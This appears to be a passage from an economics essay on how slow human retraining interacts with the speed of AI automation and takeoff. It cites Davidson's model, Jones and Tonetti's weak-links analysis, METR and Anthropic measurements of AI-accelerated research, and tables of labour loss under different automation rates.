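The assumed improvement from teaching is probably optimistic, since experiments so far have found modest gains, and the assumed damage from lost practice is far greater than the damage in Yao's data. For the next few years, AI will more likely shorten the lag than lengthen it. Explanations and simpler tools help people as soon as they start learning, while a shortage of senior staff takes a decade or more to develop.

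The balance between how much AI helps and hinders learning also differs between occupations. Office workers who move to other office jobs can benefit most from AI's help, but they can also lose the most practice. An apprentice electrician still has to pull cables and find faults in the wall, so AI takes away little of that practice but can't do much to shorten it either. Moves into such trades already take the longest.

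The faster AI improves, the bigger a problem it is that skills lose their value. If progress is slow, most people can expect to use what they learn for years, and the main risk is that too few of them get the practice to become experts. In a very fast takeoff, the problem would be persuading people to retrain, such as a claims handler who would have to spend two years learning an occupation that AI might take over in three. A shortage of experts would hardly have time to develop.

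## How long partial automation lasts in takeoff scenarios

Slow human learning can delay takeoff only if it slows the people who build AI. Davidson argues that it would slow them very little. In Davidson's model, automation matters mainly because it speeds up research on AI software and chips. AI might take over a job like truck driving completely, but in Davidson's model it is unlikely to do so for any one job in that research. Researchers would hand over parts of their jobs and keep doing the rest, so they would have to learn new tools but seldom a new occupation.

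Davidson also assumes that research depends less than the rest of the economy on things AI can't supply. Billions of copies of the smartest minds, each running at 100 times human speed, could greatly speed up research. They would increase the supply of ordinary goods and services much less, because that also requires physical infrastructure. If Davidson is right, slow retraining could limit the wider economy's output without slowing AI progress much.

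### Learning inside an AI company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mostly supports this argument. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before its coding agent came out in February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review this code, and one employee had not personally written any for about five months. They are still doing engineering, though their work has changed a lot in little more than a year.

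AI research is also becoming more automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI does. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads, it does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. These shares are rough because Claude rated how far it had automated each kind of task.

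The evaluation group METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of well-specified tasks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

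Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, METR's description of the work fits Davidson's argument. Globaia, summarising the assessment, writes that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

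Learning new tools could slow this research. If everyone at an AI company has to relearn how to work with AI once a year (h = 100%), the company loses roughly 4% to 20% of its staff's work. This range comes from the formula hτ/(1 + hτ), using the lags estimated earlier for learning a tool, two weeks to three months.

AI progress would slow by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. If small changes follow the same pattern, losing 20% of the researchers' work slows progress by about 9%, and losing 4% slows it by less than 2%. Anthropic's estimate implies that researchers would have to work roughly 40 times as fast to double the pace, in which case losing 20% of their work slows progress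 by only about 4%.

The productivity figures behind such estimates are unreliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey by the company for its sample size and how it worded its questions, and also noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. The argument about learning holds without an exact figure, provided that researchers lose weeks rather than years when their tools change and that part of AI progress doesn't depend on their time.

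### What AI research still needs from people

Researchers may need much longer to learn the work left to them than to learn the tools. Anthropic expects human review to limit AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It also thinks people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. New recruits need more than three months to learn these skills.

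The gap in judgement may be closing. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next from the same point. In April 2026, the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. The test included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers overall. Models look weaker on complete projects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

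Senior researchers have little to learn when AI takes over the coding, because they already know how to choose experiments and simply get more time to do it. Juniors have more to learn, but AI companies employ few people compared with the whole economy and can afford to hire experienced researchers from elsewhere. A shortage of good judgement could slow AI research, but faster retraining would do little to fix it.

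Davidson's argument is weaker for the physical side of AI progress. Larger models need more chips, data centres and electricity, and Anthropic says that chip production or the expansion of the power grid could turn out to be the real limit on progress. Data centres also need electricians to wire them. If electricians are scarce, the time it takes to train more of them delays AI progress, although the companies that build data centres can outbid most other customers for existing electricians.

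### The case for a short phase

If human learning hardly slows AI research, AI could automate most other work before many people have time to retrain. In 2023, Davidson estimated about a 50% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years and about an 80% chance that it lasts less than ten.

The main reason to expect a short phase is that AI can speed up its own improvement. Anthropic argues that big insights in AI are rare, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this. The tasks that AI can reliably finish alone are also getting longer quickly. In March 2024, Claude could do software tasks that took a person about four minutes. A year later it could do tasks that took an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. This length now doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, AI will manage tasks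 that take a person about 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, in early 2027.

In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, the parts of research that are still hardest for AI, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

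The best-known account of a very short phase is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers early in 2027 and is far better than people at AI research by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later pushed back their forecast for the full automation of programming by about three years, partly because they expected less help from AI before that point. This delays the phase of very fast progress but doesn't necessarily lengthen it, and the delay would give people more time to learn only if they used the extra years.

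Some early forecasts are already due. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. It is debatable whether today's models meet that description, but even Anthropic has still automated only part of its work.

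*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI research is speeding up, but much weaker evidence that faster research will automate nearly all work within a few years, because METR's estimate is mainly about tasks with clear answers.

### AI that joins as a colleague

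Faster research shortens the phase only if employers can put the new models to work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that this will be easy once AI becomes a "drop-in remote worker". Such a system would join a company like a new employee, reading old messages, using the same software as everyone else, and working on a project for weeks with little help. Weaker AI takes a lot of effort to fit into a business, so Aschenbrenner expects many firms to still be integrating it when the drop-in worker arrives. They could then go suddenly from little automation to a great deal.

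Colleagues of a drop-in AI worker would have little to learn, because most people already know how to brief a new employee and check their work. Partial automation would therefore require much less learning of new tools. But drop-in workers would also displace more people, who would need to retrain for other occupations.

When AI did only the paperwork in the insurance office, six people could settle the 200 claims a week, and four lost their jobs. Suppose a drop-in worker could also make the phone calls and settle some of the disputes, halving the remaining 72 minutes of human work per claim. The office would then need 120 hours of work a week, or three people, and seven would lose their jobs instead of four. The three who stay would have to learn very little, but the seven who leave may have to learn a great deal. The average learning lag, τ, could therefore rise even though the tool is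 easier to use.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests that AI is already becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering. Hong's tests and the Remote Labor Index give less reason to think this is happening in other work, although the best score on the index has risen more than sixfold since it came out.

### When retraining stops limiting output

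If AI automates nearly all tasks, output no longer depends on how fast people learn. The formula for the learning loss applies only to tasks people still do. When machines do everything, an economy produces as much with half the population still studying as it does when everyone has finished.

People could still be much worse off. Displaced workers need an income, and those who spent two years on a course that no longer leads to a job have lost that time. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) warns that if AI can replace most human labour, no realistic mix of retraining, job matching and help with moving may be enough to restore full employment. Retraining makes sense if the shock is temporary and the labour market recovers. If there is a lasting fall in demand for human work, the framework expects the emphasis to move towards income support and redistribution. It also cautions that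 some measures suited to a short shock could then do harm by tying people's income more firmly to having a job.

Early on, it is hard to choose a policy because both cases look the same. In both, office workers lose their jobs and look for other work, and it becomes clear only later whether that work will last.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti make the best-developed economic argument for a long phase of partial automation, which is that weak links will keep holding back output. They use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, lower than Epoch AI's.

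They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If the economy currently spends a share s of its income on those tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1%. Jones and Tonetti then assume that tasks a person could do remotely with a computer make up a third of the economy. Automating all of them would raise output by 18%, but this result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5 and would more than triple if it were 0.75.

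"Nothing else changed" means that nobody moves. The office workers whose tasks the machines have taken over don't start doing anything else. It is possible to extend the calculation to include them. Divide the economy into three equal parts, which are the work machines already do, the office work, and all other human work. When AI automates the office work completely, that part drops out of the calculation. If the office workers all move to the other human work, and do it as well as the people already there, twice as many people are doing it, and output rises by a factor of

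(1/3 + 1/3 × 2^(−2.33))^(−0.43) ≈ 1.48

The exponents come from setting σ to 0.3. Output rises by about 48% if everyone moves, compared with 18% if nobody does, so in this example moving people adds more than the automation itself. In practice the gain from moving people would be smaller, because former office workers wouldn't all be as good as experienced builders and nurses. Weak links are a reason to expect partial automation to last and slow learning to reduce output while it does.

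Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell by about 1.7% a year. This rate of decline is the automation rate, h. They got the data by asking ChatGPT to judge when machines had taken over each of a long list of tasks, and they call the measurement heroic themselves. If the estimate is about right, a two-year learning lag would mean that the US has long lost around 3% of its effective labour to people learning new work. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since most workers never had to change occupation.

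Growth in the model depends on how quickly machines improve. If they keep improving at the average pace for private business, the economy grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, h starts at about 4%, growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. A model that predicts infinite income has left something out, but the date is still useful because it shows that even on the fast path, the economy needs more than thirty years to get rid of its weak links.

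Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades, people will still comfort confused dementia patients at night, run kindergarten classes and rewire renovated buildings. If machines did 95% of tasks, output would be about 3.6 times as high as before, but growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

Coey doubts that we can learn much about AI from this model. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks at once, whereas real companies would assign their best researchers to whatever was holding everyone back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. And it relies on decades of data from before AI could do research. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

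The objection about directed research seems the strongest. A task that limits the whole economy pays very well, so automating it would be very profitable. But the task can still be hard to automate. For decades, people have wanted a robot that can do housework, and it has remained hard to build even though it would have been very profitable.

### Organisations and physical work

Most jobs are in organisations that change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will decide how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but testing a drug on patients still takes years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the largest economic effects to take decades.

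Much of this delay is unrelated to how quickly workers learn, and it can reduce the harm from slow learning. If an insurer needs five years to approve an AI system and redesign its claims process, its staff have five years' notice. The two delays overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum. Slow organisations lower h, so fewer people are learning new work at any moment.

Expert forecasts also suggest a long phase of partial automation. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and practised forecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median forecaster 2047. If the share of tasks automated rose from 20% now to 95% in 2050 at a steady rate, h would be about 12% a year. That is several times the historical pace but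 far slower than the pace in *AI 2027*. The forecasts are for what AI will be able to do, and employers would take longer to use it. But the milestone covers every occupation, so a few that are hard to automate could delay it for years after AI had taken over most office work.

Physical work could make partial automation last even longer. Once a model can do legal research, a company can run as many copies as it has chips for, and it can replace them all with a better model through a software update. But each robot that wires houses has to be built in a factory, and so does each improved robot that replaces it. South Korea's stock of buildings and machines grew by about 13% a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 19 years.

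*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, the essay that gives these figures, argues that they aren't a real limit. It points out that complex equipment such as an MRI scanner is expensive mostly because making it takes so much skilled labour. If AI supplied that labour almost for free, factories could produce equipment far more cheaply. Energy alone wouldn't stop an economy from doubling annually, because solar panels take only about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. This is a good argument that past growth rates aren't an upper limit, but it doesn't show that robots will soon be able to do a plumber's job. The essay's author is an engineer who presents these ideas as a way of learning about the subject.

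Office work and physical work may therefore go through partial automation at very different speeds. Retraining matters most in this case, because office workers lose their tasks quickly while the physical work they could move to lasts for decades. The occupations that Korinek and colleagues classify as cognitive employ 62% of US workers. If half of these workers had to leave over five years, about 6% of the workforce would have to move each year, and if retraining took two years, about 12% would be retraining at any time.

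The other occupations, which employ 38% of workers, would have to add more than four workers for every five they have now. If they could grow by only 12% a year, as in the earlier example of a trade with one trainee for every four experienced workers, absorbing everyone would take just over five years. They could barely keep up, and only if customers wanted that much more of what they produce.

Governments could speed up such moves somewhat by changing licensing rules. About 24% of US workers hold a licence or certificate, and Anthropic proposes paying states to recognise each other's licences and to shorten the path to qualifying. If this cut a two-year lag by three months, with h at 20%, the loss of effective labour would fall from 29% to 26%.

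### Fast growth without full automation

A long phase of partial automation needn't be a phase of slow growth. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes Davidson's model and puts a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever do, for example because the law reserves some work for people or customers prefer a human. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports these results for the growth of world output:

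| Most tasks AI can ever do | Highest yearly growth | Years with growth of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | none |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |

Double-digit growth lasts decades only if AI can eventually do about 90% of tasks or more. If AI can do at most 60%, it lasts about ten years. Growth eventually falls again because of the tasks that AI never does, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

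The same essay includes a scenario in which AI can eventually do every task, but some tasks need much more computing power than the rest. If 30% of tasks need a million times more, full automation comes 12 years after growth first passes 10%. If half of tasks need a billion times more, it comes 41 years after. The model assumes AI was automating no tasks in 2023, when the essay was written, so these intervals are more useful than the model's calendar dates.

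All these figures assume, like Davidson's, that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Suppose AI took ten years to automate 60% of tasks and then stopped for good. The average h would be about 9%, and with a two-year lag roughly 15% of effective labour would be missing during those ten years. Growth would still be very fast. Once automation stopped, nobody new would need to retrain, and four years later only about one in seven of the people who were learning when it stopped would still be learning. A permanent ceiling on automation is therefore the case in which everyone still working eventually catches up.

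### Speed and learning time together

The table combines three speeds of automation with two learning lags. An h of 3% is in the range of Jones and Tonetti's estimates, and an h of 100% gives a takeoff of about three years. Because automation is continuous, an h of 100% means that 37% of the tasks not yet automated at the start are left after one year and 14% after two. The three-month lag represents learning to use a tool, and the two-year lag represents moving to a very different occupation.

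| | h = 3% a year | h = 20% a year | h = 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of effective labour, three-month lag | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Loss of effective labour, two-year lag | 6% | 29% | 67% |
| Time for AI to go from 20% to 95% of tasks | 92 years | 14 years | 2.8 years |
| Delay in labour input, two-year lag | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |

The faster AI automates tasks, the more labour is missing at each moment, and the sooner the shortage stops mattering. In the slowest case with a two-year lag, 6% of the workforce's contribution is missing for most of a century, a total loss of about five years of everyone's work. In the fastest case, two thirds is missing for less than three years, a total loss of less than two years of everyone's work.

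The last row gives the loss as a delay, assuming that σ is 0.5 and AI labour is abundant. The delay is the extra time total labour input, T, takes to reach a given level because people take two years to learn new work. It is shorter in a fast takeoff, but it is a much larger share of the takeoff. Seven months is about a fifth of a takeoff that lasts 2.8 years, while a year is about 1% of one that lasts 92 years.

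T would still rise steeply even with a loss of 67%. Starting with nobody retraining, the loss would reach 52% after one year, when AI would have automated 63% of the tasks that people did at the start. T would then be 3.6 times its starting level, compared with 7.4 times if everyone could move immediately. With an h of 3%, T would have risen by only about 4% in the same year. Slow learning therefore removes much of the gain from a fast takeoff, but T still grows faster than in a gradual one. Households might not feel any richer, though, if half the workforce had no wage and the gains went to the owners of AI.

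The loss of 67% is probably too high in one respect, because it assumes that every displaced worker has to make a far move. If only one in five did, and the others could start their new tasks at once, the loss with an h of 100% would be 29%. But near moves would be harder to find in a fast takeoff.

In other respects it is too low. At an h of 100%, training places would run out almost immediately and people would have to wait. Many would finish after AI had automated the task they trained for, and would have to begin another course. If AI automates tasks in random order, the chance that a given task still needs people after a two-year course is 94% when h is 3%, 67% when it is 20%, and 14% when it is 100%.

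The odds are much better for tool learning. After three months, a task still has a 78% chance of needing people, even at the highest speed. In a fast takeoff, a short course that makes someone useful quickly keeps most of its value, while a degree loses nearly all of it unless the student picks work that AI will automate late.

### Training for work that may vanish

An employer has even less reason than a worker to pay for training that may soon be useless, because the worker can also leave. Suppose training a worker costs the firm six months of that worker's pay, and trained staff quit at a rate of 20% a year. The firm recovers its money only from the difference between what the worker produces and what it pays them, and only until the worker quits or AI takes over the task. If h, the yearly rate at which AI takes over the task, is 3%, that difference has to be at least 12% of pay for the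 training to be worthwhile. The minimum rises to 20% of pay if h is 20%, and to 60% if h is 100%.

Few firms earn a 60% margin on an ordinary employee, so in a fast takeoff most would stop paying for long courses. They would instead hire people who already had the skill, or wait for AI to automate the work. They would probably keep teaching people to use AI tools. If that training costs two weeks' pay, a 5% margin is enough to recover the cost even in the fastest takeoff.

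If few people can do the last tasks that AI can't do, each may be worth several times an ordinary wage, and a firm that is losing large orders for lack of electricians might gladly pay for a course that is useful for only a year. But a competitor could offer the electricians higher pay as soon as they qualify, in which case the firm that trained them would get very little. Workers might then have to pay for their own training when many of them have just lost an income.

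A lot depends on how long employers expect partial automation to last, and they could easily be wrong. Suppose construction firms expect robots to wire houses within three years and stop training electricians, but the robots take ten. If one electrician in 36 retires each year, the trade shrinks by about a quarter over those ten years, even if nobody leaves for other reasons. If firms make the opposite mistake and spend two years training people for a job that lasts only one more, they waste most of the cost of the training. That waste does far less damage to the economy than a shortage of electricians, but it is the loss that shows up in a firm's own accounts.

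Governments could therefore have a reason to pay for training that employers won't. Anthropic proposes tax credits, paid over several years, for companies that adopt AI but keep their staff and move them into substantially different roles. It acknowledges that such credits can keep unproductive firms going and invite fraud. The credits also suit a slow takeoff better than a fast one. If takeoff lasted three years, AI might take over the new roles before the company had received most of the money.
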